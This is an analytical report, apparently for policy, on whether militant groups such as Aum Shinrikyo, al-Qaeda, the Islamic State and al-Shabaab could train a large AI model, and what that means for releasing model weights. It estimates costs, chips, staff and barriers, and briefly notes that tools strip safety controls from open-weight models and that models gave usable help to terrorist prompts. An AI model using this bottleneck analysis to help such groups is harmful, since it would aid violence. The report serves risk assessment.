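Most militant groups have never tried anything of the kind. The failed predictions of mass-casualty attacks that *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* criticizes are therefore weak evidence about what groups can do. Selection can also make groups look more capable than they are, because researchers study projects that groups finished, such as the IRA's mortars and the Zetas' radios.

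### From the laboratory to software

Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews of *Barriers to Bioweapons*, asked whether its conclusions would hold for new gene-editing tools. She asked which skills a new tool still requires, which it makes unnecessary, and when tacit knowledge matters. The same questions apply to training an AI model, where the answers are more favorable to a militant group than they are in biology.

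Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers biological weapons especially hard to develop because living things change and react to handling, whereas nuclear materials have predictable physical properties. Software is more predictable still, since the same code run on the same data gives much the same result, and programs can be copied exactly. Aum lost know-how by moving its laboratory, but an AI team that moves to another city can bring all its code and every saved version of its model. Trials are also safer, because a failed test of a small model does not poison anyone or produce a smell that neighbors could complain about.

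Results are also easier to check, because software measures a model's progress during training. Even a leader with no technical knowledge can test the finished model by asking it questions, so his subordinates would have more trouble fooling him than Aum's managers had fooling Asahara. They could still inflate the model's scores by training it on questions from published tests, and he might not notice.

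Much of the knowledge is public, too. Companies and universities publish papers, code and complete models, while governments keep what they know about biological weapons secret. Thousands of people learn to train small models legally, and a recruit could arrive with that experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new technology removes the need for skill. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, new tools and AI require new expertise to solve the problems they create. She was talking about biological weapons, and the point is weaker for software, where a beginner can run a chatbot's code at once and see whether it works.

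The advantages shrink as the training run gets larger. A beginner can repeat a small experiment fifty times and learn from each mistake, which is how people acquire tacit knowledge. At GPT-4 scale, a day of downtime costs over $400,000, so a group could not afford to learn that way. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, and the people who recognize them have usually seen them on another large cluster. Secrecy also becomes harder, because the people who manage the data, the model and the machines have to share information whenever something breaks. Nearly everyone with this experience got it at companies that own or rent large clusters. A militant group would have to recruit these people or let its own members learn on the full-size run.

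## Setting the groups against a large training run

Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State were all at their richest before large language models existed, so none of them had to decide whether to train one. The comparison is therefore hypothetical, and assumes that each group had the money, people and territory of its best years but faced the prices and rules of late 2026.

### Money in 2026 dollars

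The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) stood at 337.5 for October 2026. US Inflation Calculator lists yearly averages of 152.4 for 1995, 177.1 for 2001, 236.7 for 2014 and 237.0 for 2015. By these figures, one dollar from 1995 is worth roughly $2.21 in October 2026 money, and one from 2001 is worth $1.91. For the Islamic State's best two years, the values are $1.43 for 2014 and $1.42 for 2015. The index tracks what American households buy, whereas Aum's wealth was mostly Japanese land, so the converted figures show little more than scale.

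The costs of the two final runs, $38 million at GPT-4 scale and $950 million at Grok 4 scale, come from the earlier calculation using the October price of renting an H100. The cost of a current frontier program is harder to estimate. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025 (about $20 billion in 2026 dollars). That figure covers salaries and several models, so it is too high for any one model, but it may be too low for 2026 because OpenAI's costs are rising quickly. The extrapolated frontier run of mid-2026, at $4.8 billion, gives a similar total of about $19 billion if the total compute bill is again four times the cost of the final run.

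The table divides each group's money by these three costs. A figure of 1 means exactly enough.

| Group and estimate | In 2026 dollars | GPT-4-scale run ($38 million) | Grok 4-scale run ($950 million) | Frontier program ($20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, all assets in 1995: $1 billion | $2.2 billion | 58 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| Al-Qaeda, income in 2001: $30 million | $57 million | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
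| Islamic State, revenue in 2014: $1.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 71 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| Islamic State, revenue in 2015: $1 billion | $1.4 billion | 37 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Al-Shabaab, revenue in 2025: $200 million | $210 million | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The estimates for Aum, the Islamic State in 2014 and al-Shabaab are at the top of their ranges, and Aum's figure is everything it owned, which it could have spent only once. Even so, no group could have paid for a year of OpenAI's research, or for Anthropic's model training in 2025, which cost $4.1 billion according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. Measured against Anthropic's spending, the figures in the last column would be nearly five times larger but still below 1.

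No group can put all its money into one project, so the next table assumes that leaders free up 5% or 20% of it, with the 5% figure first in each cell. The 5% share is the one used earlier for the Islamic State and al-Shabaab. A 20% share is barely plausible for al-Qaeda, because it would have come to $6 million a year in the dollars of the time, when the group had only $10 million to $20 million left after paying the Taliban.

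| Group | Free money | GPT-4-scale run | Grok 4-scale run | Frontier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, 1995 | $110 million / $440 million | 2.9 / 12 | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.006 / 0.02 |
| Al-Qaeda, 2001 | $3 million / $11 million | 0.08 / 0.30 | 0.003 / 0.01 | 0.0001 / 0.0006 |
| Islamic State, 2014 | $135 million / $540 million | 3.6 / 14 | 0.14 / 0.57 | 0.007 / 0.03 |
| Islamic State, 2015 | $71 million / $285 million | 1.9 / 7.5 | 0.07 / 0.30 | 0.004 / 0.01 |
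| Al-Shabaab, 2025 | $10 million / $42 million | 0.3 / 1.1 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.0005 / 0.002 |

With 5% of their money, Aum and the Islamic State could have paid for a GPT-4-scale run. A Grok 4-scale run would have cost roughly ten times that 5%, and a frontier program between 150 and 280 times. Al-Shabaab would need almost four times 5% of its money for a GPT-4-scale run and about ninety times for a Grok 4-scale run. Al-Qaeda would need 13 times its 5% for a GPT-4-scale run. If each group spent 20%, al-Shabaab could just pay for a GPT-4-scale run, but no group could pay for a Grok 4-scale run.

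Aum could have paid for a GPT-4-scale run even if the doubtful $1 billion figure is wrong. It spent about $30 million on the chemical plant it built in 1993, a project that failed. That is $70 million in 2026 dollars, nearly twice the price of the run. The Islamic State never came close to its theoretical limit. Its arms committee had a regular budget of $12 million a year, most of which presumably went on mortar rounds. That is about $17 million today, less than half the price of the run.

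The $38 million covers only a successful final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, so total research compute cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs. MiniMax, which had the smallest budget of the three, still spent $141 million in a year. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip experiments because others have already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and they say that three companies are too few to settle it. An estimate of $38 million to $150 million for an imitator's compute is therefore probably low.

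Salaries would add to the cost of the training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that research staff made up between 29% and 49% of the cost of developing four large models, including the shares companies give employees. A terrorist group could not offer valuable shares, so it would have to pay cash or rely on people willing to work for the cause. If it needed the equivalent of 57 full-time people for two years (a figure explained below), at the study's typical $330,000 a year each, the bill would be about $38 million, as much as the run itself. Excluding shares, it would be about $23 million. A GPT-4-size program would then cost between $60 million and $190 million.

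Aum might not have had to pay most of the wages, because its monks had already given it everything they owned. If al-Shabaab set aside 5% of its highest estimated income, it would need almost six years to save the lower sum and 18 to save the higher. On money alone, then, Aum and the Islamic State could have afforded to train a model of GPT-4's size, al-Shabaab might be able to after years of saving, and al-Qaeda could not.

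### Why cash is not access

Renting looks cheap because a developer needs the chips for only a few months. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during training. Buying that hardware outright would have cost $800 million, and a group that could not rent would face a bill of that kind.

Prices have changed since GPT-4, but the gap remains. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, or $38 million a megawatt. At that rate, a site with the 11 megawatts that a GPT-4-scale run needs at its peak would cost about $420 million. This is probably too high, because newer chips do more computation per megawatt, though a small buyer would pay more per chip than Microsoft does. Only Aum and the Islamic State of 2014 could have paid for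 it, and only by spending a fifth of everything they had.

To rent computing power, a group needs a cloud company to accept it as a customer. In January 2024 the United States Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* that the companies would also have had to report any deal that they knew, or had strong reason to suspect, could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce secretary, had militants in mind as well as China. She told Reuters that "non-state actors" should not be able to train models on American clouds, according to the technology site BTW Media. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws,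 lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

Export controls are not much more relevant, because the United States wrote them with China in mind. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a rule that had sorted countries into tiers for access to chips. At the same time, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, it warned suppliers that they might need a license to provide chips or cloud services for training Chinese companies' models if they knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These controls matter to a militant group mostly because they have made sellers used to asking where the chips are going.

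Terrorism law is a much bigger obstacle. American law makes it a crime to knowingly supply a designated foreign terrorist organization with money, equipment or services, and al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and al-Shabaab are on the list. United Nations sanctions require member states to freeze the groups' assets. Executives of a cloud company that knowingly rented them chips would risk prison for a $38 million contract. By comparison, Gopal and Jayaprakash report in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* that one mid-sized provider had just signed four contracts averaging more than $1 billion each.

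These laws work only if the seller or the bank finds out who the customer is, and sellers have failed to do so before. The Turkish fertilizer dealer ordered nearly $200,000 worth of food additive for the Islamic State. A GPT-4-scale run costs about 190 times as much, and the customer has to negotiate for thousands of linked machines, prove that it can pay and stay in contact with the provider's engineers for months. This gives the provider and the bank many more chances to question who the customer is.

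Even an honest customer may have to wait for chips or pay more for them. Nebius, the provider in Gopal and Jayaprakash's report, raised its prices for selected Nvidia chips by between 17% and 21% in October 2026, its second increase in three months. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean article, reports that the rent on an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to September 7, and attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips. A rise of that size adds about $8 million to a GPT-4-scale run, which is most of what al-Shabaab could set aside in a year at 5%. By mid-October the rent had fallen back to $2.74. A company can sign a contract early or borrow to cover such a rise, but either would be very difficult for a group that moves its money by courier and hawala.

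Of these groups, only Aum would have had a realistic chance of being accepted as a customer by a modern chip company. Until March 1995 it was a registered religious corporation with a computer shop, and no government had put it on a terrorist list, so sanctions screening would not have stopped it. It was also an established customer of foreign electronics suppliers. Whether a chip company would have accepted it is still unclear, particularly after newspapers began to connect it with a lawyer's disappearance.

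### Eight megawatts in a war zone

A group that managed to buy the chips would then need electricity to run them. The 8 megawatts that a GPT-4-scale run draws on average would not attract much attention in an industrial city. Aum's compound near Mount Fuji could draw on a working national grid, so electricity would probably have been one of its smaller problems.

In rural Somalia or Afghanistan, the same load would require generators. A diesel generator produces about 3.7 kilowatt-hours from a liter of fuel, so the run would burn about 50,000 liters a day. Nearly two large tanker trucks of fuel would have to arrive every day for three months at a building full of cooling equipment. The Islamic State had oil, but from autumn 2015 the coalition was bombing its refineries and trucks, and was unlikely to ignore repeated fuel deliveries to one site.

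One of Boko Haram's AI units had a solar-powered site that had to run laptops, phones and a connection to somebody else's data center, and 23 people could move all of it. A cluster of 6,400 chips contains hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment and cannot be moved quickly. If a strike wrecked it on the 80th day of training, the group would lose the machines, and the weights saved up to then would be useful only if it could find other machines to finish the training.

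A smaller cluster running for longer would draw less power. Using 1,600 chips instead of 6,400 cuts the load to about 2 megawatts, but the run then takes a year, and the group has to keep the site secure throughout. This option isn't available at the scale of Grok 4. The 205 megawatts would have to come from a power station, and a group that controlled one would also be using it to supply a city.

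The Islamic State, al-Qaeda and al-Shabaab could not get the chips and power for a training run at GPT-4 or Grok 4 scale. Aum might have been able to at GPT-4 scale while it was still legal. At Grok 4 scale, it would have needed 160,000 chips and had to compete for them with customers like OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

### About sixty experienced people

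OpenAI credits 284 people on GPT-4. Many of them must have worked on it only briefly, and Cottier and colleagues assume that a typical contributor gave it about a fifth of a full working week, which is equivalent to 57 people working full time. The assumption is rough, since their range for each contributor runs from 5% to 80%, but the result is close to the 70 or so people who worked at Inflection. GPT-3, OpenAI's much smaller model of 2020, had only 25 listed contributors, so small teams have done important work in this field, though they were teams of specialists backed by a company.

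Aum's science ministry had over 300 members, but the handful who ran its weapons research had never managed a comparable project. Al-Qaeda had two known leads for its anthrax project, and the head of its nuclear work was reportedly self-taught. The Islamic State did best, with a few small teams of scientists and one veteran of Iraq's state chemical program, whom it lost after seven months.

The 57 people who have trained models should be compared with the experienced specialists each group had on its hardest project. The Islamic State had perhaps one, and the others had none. A group today could do somewhat better by recruiting people who have trained small models. But such a recruit would be in roughly the same position as Aum's chemist in the summer of 1993, who had a process that worked in the laboratory but whose superior wanted him to produce 70 tons.

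A group would have to pay engineers far more than the study's typical $330,000 a year to leave comfortable, legal jobs for a place under aerial bombardment, or find engineers who already believed in its cause. The Islamic State advertised for scientists and got some recruits from Western countries, but no public account describes any militant group recruiting someone who had worked on a large training run. All four groups fail this requirement, al-Qaeda and Aum by the widest margin.

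### Two quiet years

Two years is a reasonable guess for how long the program would take a militant group, and a single serious failure would make it longer. A year to collect data, test small models and get the cluster working, followed by 90 days of training, would be quick for a first attempt. OpenAI had trained several large models before GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run still took between 90 and 165 days.

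Measured against two years, the records look better than one might expect:

- Aum worked from 1992 until New Year's Day 1995 without having to dismantle its laboratories, a stretch of up to three years.
- Al-Qaeda's anthrax project lasted from early 1999 until the invasion of October 2001, a little over two and a half years.
- The Islamic State had about seven months in Mosul before the air strike that killed its chief chemical specialist, and its chemists had no undisturbed laboratory from then on.

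Aum and al-Qaeda had enough undisturbed time for a large training run, though neither could have known this in advance. The Islamic State, the richest and best organized of the three, had the least. Its workshops stayed productive under attack because they were scattered, but a training cluster has to stay in one place. Al-Shabaab has survived in Somalia for almost two decades under regular air attack, but a movement that can retreat is much easier to protect than a building.

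The groups rank in the reverse order on management. The Islamic State's inspectors and daily reports are the best evidence in these records that a militant group could run a large technical operation, at least when the work is routine. Al-Qaeda kept the September 11 plot funded and on course for almost two years, so it might have had the patience, but its habit of keeping teams apart would have ruined a training run. Aum fails outright because its leaders began mass production without confirming that their product worked. Al-Shabaab collects taxes efficiently over a large area, which is evidence of discipline but little evidence of research ability.

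### What would the group get for its money?

A group that could do all this would still need a reason to. Islamic State fighters reportedly earned between $100 and $1,000 a month in the money of the time. At those wages, the price of one GPT-4-scale run would pay between 2,200 and 22,000 fighters for a year. It would cover the cost of the September 11 plot at least 40 times over, and it is more than al-Shabaab spends on weapons in a year and a half.

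A model of its own would appeal to a terrorist group because it wouldn't refuse requests, no company could read the conversations, and nobody could close the account. But the group can get all of this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to keep terrorists off the internet, notes that free tools can remove the safety controls from such a model and that nobody can recall it afterwards.

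Many groups may not need even that. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts, drawn from real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models. It judged that around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, while 57% were full refusals. Usability was the assessors' opinion, and each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, so the test doesn't show that anyone could carry out an attack with the answers. It does show that avoiding refusals is, by itself, a weak reason to spend $38 million on training a model.

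People disagree about how useful such help is. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that many terrorist attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that better access to information can overcome both. Byman and Subrahmanian, in the CSIS brief, agree about the causes but think AI can't remove them, since attackers also panic, lack experience and make careless mistakes. But they cite an Indian charge sheet from May 2026 that reportedly accuses a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch of using ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a rocket. Militants have a strong reason to use AI if Breaking Defense is right, and a somewhat weaker one if CSIS is. Either way, they have no reason to train it, because they can already buy the help they want or get it free.

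The one thing a group can't download is a model more capable than any that developers have released. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* describes as theoretical the possibility that terrorists could use generative AI to develop new methods of attack. If only a withheld frontier model could do that, a group might badly want one. But to train one itself, it would have to match the leading companies, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the cost of serving its customers. A training run at GPT-4 scale would give the group something like the best model of early 2023. Byman and Subrahmanian think the newest free models are probably not far behind those of the large companies, so the group would have paid a great deal for a model worse than those anyone can download.

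This argument depends on the group comparing costs and benefits, as al-Qaeda's accountant certainly did. Aum often didn't, preferring to make things itself even when buying was quicker, and its leader, Asahara, took ideas for weapons from cartoons. He might well have ordered his followers to build an artificial mind because he had been told about one in a television series. The Islamic State might have seen some propaganda value in having its own model, but modifying and renaming a free one would have served just as well.

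### Which obstacle comes first

These verdicts are for a model of GPT-4's size, with each group at its peak.

| Group | Money | Chips and power | Staff | Management | Freedom from interruption | First obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum | Enough | Possible while it was legal | None with experience | Poor | Probably enough | Staff |
| Al-Qaeda | Too little | No | None with experience | Good for plots, unsuited to research | Just enough | Money |
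| Islamic State | Enough in 2014 and 2015 | No | Far too few | Good for routine production | Too little | Chips |
| Al-Shabaab | Only after years of saving | No | No sign of any | Untested in research | Unlikely | Money, then chips |

No group passes all five, and the groups have different strengths. A group with both Aum's legal status and the Islamic State's managers would have been more worrying than either. Nothing obvious prevents a group from having both, although one that governs territory by force will find it hard to stay off the sanctions lists.

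The conclusions about chips and staff are firmer than those about money. Halving the price of compute would noticeably shorten the years al-Shabaab would need to save, but doubling the Islamic State's revenue would not have gained it a willing chip supplier. The staff estimate is the least certain number in the comparison. If 20 good people were enough, instead of 57, a lucky group might find them, and Aum's results would then have depended almost entirely on whether Asahara let them work.

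For a current frontier model, money would be the first obstacle for every group in the table. Even the Islamic State in 2014, spending 5% of its income, could not have paid for a hundredth of the program. A lack of chips, electricity or staff would also have been enough on its own to stop it.

Cost no longer rules out the two richest groups training a model like those of several years ago. They are held back because they lack people who have done it before and a supplier willing to deal with them. They would also have very little reason to try, since other people already give away the models closest to what these groups could afford to train.

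## What could change the answer, and what it means for releasing model weights

Four developments could overturn the verdict: cheaper training, government sponsorship, AI systems that stand in for the missing engineers, or a small model that proves dangerous enough. The $38 million for a GPT-4-scale run and the $950 million for a Grok 4-scale run are prices for a fixed amount of calculation. A militant group would care more about what the finished model could do, and the price of reaching a given level of ability falls much faster than the price of calculation.

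### The falling price of a given ability

Each year, chips do about 1.3 times as much calculation per dollar as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Developers also find better methods and data, so they can train equally capable models with less calculation. This algorithmic progress matters far more than cheaper chips, but estimates of its speed differ by more than a factor of ten.

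The usual estimate, that the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper covers the years up to 2023 and only the first phase of training, in which a model learns from raw text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. Models within each generation of Meta's Llama differ in size but were trained with the same methods, so their scores show how much ability extra compute adds. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points on this scale, while better methods add 0.297 points a year at the frontier. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability therefore falls by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). Estimates of this factor from the three Llama generations ranged from 4 to 20, and the full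 range of uncertainty is 1 to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development, has a much higher estimate. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers match a level of performance that others reached first. For each test score, it tracks the smallest training run that had achieved the score by each date and calculates how fast that size fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

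The method is fragile, since one score level implied a factor of 2 and another almost 30,000. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and the author accepted this as a limitation. But the same reader agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catching up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, though its author admits that the guess might change from day to day.

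These rates give a rough timetable. By the formula used earlier, a training run like Grok 4's cost about $700 million in July 2025. If better methods cut that cost by a factor of g each year, it falls to $30 million after ln(700/30) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Yearly gain from methods | Time to reach $30 million | Date, counting from July 2025 | Time if chips also improve 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
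| 3 times | 2.9 years | May 2028 | 2.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.8 years | April 2027 | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.1 years | August 2026 | 1.0 year |

The last column may be too optimistic, because H100 rental prices rose in 2026. But a model as capable as Grok 4 already costs less to train than the table predicts. In January 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of test results, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute. At the October price, the final training run would cost $11 million.

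Grok 4 makes progress look faster than it was, because it used a lot of compute for its score. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored slightly higher with about an eighth of the compute, although Epoch AI calls the compute estimates for both models speculative. Still, money is a weaker obstacle than a comparison based on compute suggests. If a developer's total compute bill is four to ten times the cost of its final training run, a program like Kimi K2.5's would cost roughly $44 million to $110 million before salaries. Aum and the Islamic State could have covered all or much of that with 5% of their money. A training run of GPT-4's size would also produce a far better model than GPT-4 if the group could use current methods.

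Epoch AI describes a possible future in which, soon after AI can help novices develop biological weapons, "the novices will have enough compute to train these LLMs themselves". That depends on whether they can easily copy the improvements.

One reason for doubt is that some improvements may work mainly for large developers. An earlier estimate was that training methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested improvements one at a time on small models and added results from other research. At small budgets, it could explain a gain of less than 100 times. At larger budgets, most of the gain it could explain came from two changes that help more as runs grow: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and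 its training data. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or only about 2.5-fold a year.

This is weak protection against a group with tens of millions of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models of at most 29 million weights and extrapolated to runs of about 10²³ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found the effect of scale negligible. Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, $30 million buys about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the October price, over a hundred times the scale they extrapolated to. Their finding is more reassuring about a group with $30,000. It also suggests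 that past rates of progress may not last, since developers can switch to the Transformer only once.

A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a better one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A militant group could do this too, but it would first need access to the better model.

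Falling costs therefore reduce the money obstacle and part of the chip obstacle. Kimi K2.5's training compute would require about 1,900 H100s instead of 6,400, running for 90 days and drawing about 2.4 megawatts. A supplier who knew who the customer was would still risk prison. The $11 million figure also assumes engineers as experienced as Moonshot's, and a team that had never trained a large model would waste a good deal of compute.

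### Why leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the companies that spend the most. Those companies reach each new ability first and are working on the next one by the time others catch up.

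A leading training run in mid-2026 may have cost $4.8 billion. The cost of matching that model would drop to $30 million in 4.6 years if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, in 2.8 years at a factor of 6, and in 1.8 years at a factor of 16. A group with a fixed $30 million would therefore be about two to five years behind the frontier, even if it trained as skillfully as the leaders. Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone can use each improvement and that nobody's budget changes. But the leaders keep some methods secret and have raised their spending faster than others, so the gap should be wider.

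The performance effect is reassuring only if what matters is having a better model than others. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks reaches a ceiling, after which a better model is no more useful and latecomers catch up. If a model can already answer a militant group's questions, it stays just as useful to the group when OpenAI releases a better one. The leaders' advantage then helps only if someone uses it for defense, such as by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

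### A sponsor with a data center

A government could solve a terrorist group's problems with chips, electricity and police raids all at once by giving it computing power. The hardest work would then happen somewhere the group doesn't control, as with the missiles Iran supplies to the Houthis. This would be a fairly modest contribution from a country with large data centers, where a GPT-4-scale training run is now a small job.

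If a government lent the group thousands of chips, the group would still have nobody who knew how to use them. The government would have to lend engineers too, and at that point it would be training the model itself. It would be simpler to give the group finished weights, which fit on ordinary disks, or an account on the government's own servers.

A cautious government would prefer to give the group an account rather than a copy of the weights, because it could see what the group asks and cut off its access, but it couldn't take back the weights. CSIS expects sponsors in general to choose limited, deniable help that avoids a direct confrontation with a stronger enemy, and a state might find it hard to deny supplying its own advanced model. Supplying an open-weight model would be much easier to deny, since anyone could have downloaded it, but the group could also download it without a sponsor.

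A terrorist group could therefore get a strong model from a state sponsor without training one itself. The history of militant groups provides very little evidence about how likely this is, because it depends on whether a government with such a model would decide to share it. CSIS credits Iran with "meaningful cyber capabilities", but these are far short of what a frontier AI laboratory has.

### Hiring AI instead of engineers

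The hardest obstacle for most of the groups was a lack of experienced staff, and AI systems now do part of the work such staff would do. Cunningham and colleagues study whether AI could speed up its own development without more people or chips. In their model, better methods produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better methods. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity.

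Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Gains reported for AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it has been getting stronger. They describe the calculation as rough.

A militant group wouldn't need to pass the 15% threshold, because it would be copying methods instead of inventing them. The 9% productivity gain per point matters more. The best OpenAI models gained about 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That would roughly double productivity, so 28 people could do the work of the 57 assumed earlier. Another 8 points would reduce the number to 14. This extrapolates a long way from a rough estimate, but if it is even half right, the number of engineers needed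 will not remain an obstacle for many more years.

The estimate describes people who already know the job. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress could stall if AI helps with only some parts of research and people still have to do the rest, including judging what is worth trying. It is easy to imagine AI making a team of experts twice as fast, but much harder to predict its effect on a team in which nobody can tell whether its diagnosis of a failing run is sensible. Aum's leaders overruled the one chemist who understood the problem, and they might have overruled an AI adviser too. On the other hand, an AI adviser would have been trained on the published papers, and fear of Murai would not have affected its advice.

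The group would also need an AI system good enough to run the project. If it used a company's product, the company could notice months of questions about a large private cluster and close the account. If an open-weight model were good enough, the group would only want to train its own model to get one better than any free model. An AI system doing the engineering can't produce that without chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents University of Chicago research that found the biggest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and test.

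If AI could do all the research as well and as cheaply as people, a lack of skilled staff would no longer hold the group back. It would still have to find a supplier and protect the site. Of the four developments, this one is the most likely to make the historical record obsolete, because much of that record concerns people who lacked the right experience.

### When a small model is enough

Some harmful uses don't need a large model. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, examined test results for more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the model size needed to score 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power an attacker would need to repeat known disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning scams and similar frauds with AI. Nearly all could run on consumer hardware.

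Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on tests, and that nobody has fully proven that models under 30 billion weights are good enough for all these campaigns. Stricter limits on computing power wouldn't help much, because the ordinary business and scientific uses Puri examined need more computing power than the frauds do.

A small model can still be expensive to train. Training 30 billion weights on as much text as Llama 3.1-405B was trained on would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $5 million at the October price. But a group that wants such a model for fraud can download one instead.

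Specialized scientific models are a more serious exception. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. They warn that related tools might help someone develop biological weapons. Any of the groups here could afford the compute to train a model that size. They would still need suitable data and someone who understood the results, and they would then have to do the laboratory work, at which Aum's biologists failed. CSIS also lists hands-on skill, equipment and materials among the barriers that AI does not remove.

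The finding that militant groups can't train a large model covers only the abilities unique to large general-purpose models. These groups might still be able to train a smaller model that is dangerous. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models and later in cheaper ones.

### Is withholding the weights futile?

The argument about militant groups and open weights has three steps:

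1. It is futile to withhold a model from a group that can build an equivalent one itself.
2. Militant groups cannot build the equivalent of a leading large model.
3. So a developer that publishes such a model's weights gives these groups something they could not have made.

The history of Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State supports the second step, at least until AI can replace the engineers. That step doesn't hold for governments and large companies. If the aim is to keep a model's abilities from China, for example, someone has to make a separate case that China's laboratories couldn't reproduce them.

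The third step does not show that withholding weights works, because another developer may release a model that is just as good. This is the best reply supporters of open weights have, and there is good evidence for it.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the top open-weight model for hacking and other cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag was about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

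Public tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. Part of that difference may arise because the outside companies that run open models for the private tests run them badly. Even if the lag were doubled, it would be only eight months. The AI newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep taking on more valuable tasks.

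A developer that withholds a model on its own therefore delays militant groups by roughly four to eight months. If all developers withheld theirs, a group with $30 million would have to wait until it could afford to train an equivalent. That would take two to five years, or longer if the group lacked staff. People who call restriction futile usually mean restriction by one company. The case for restriction is much stronger if most companies take part, but nobody has shown how to get Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Meta to agree.

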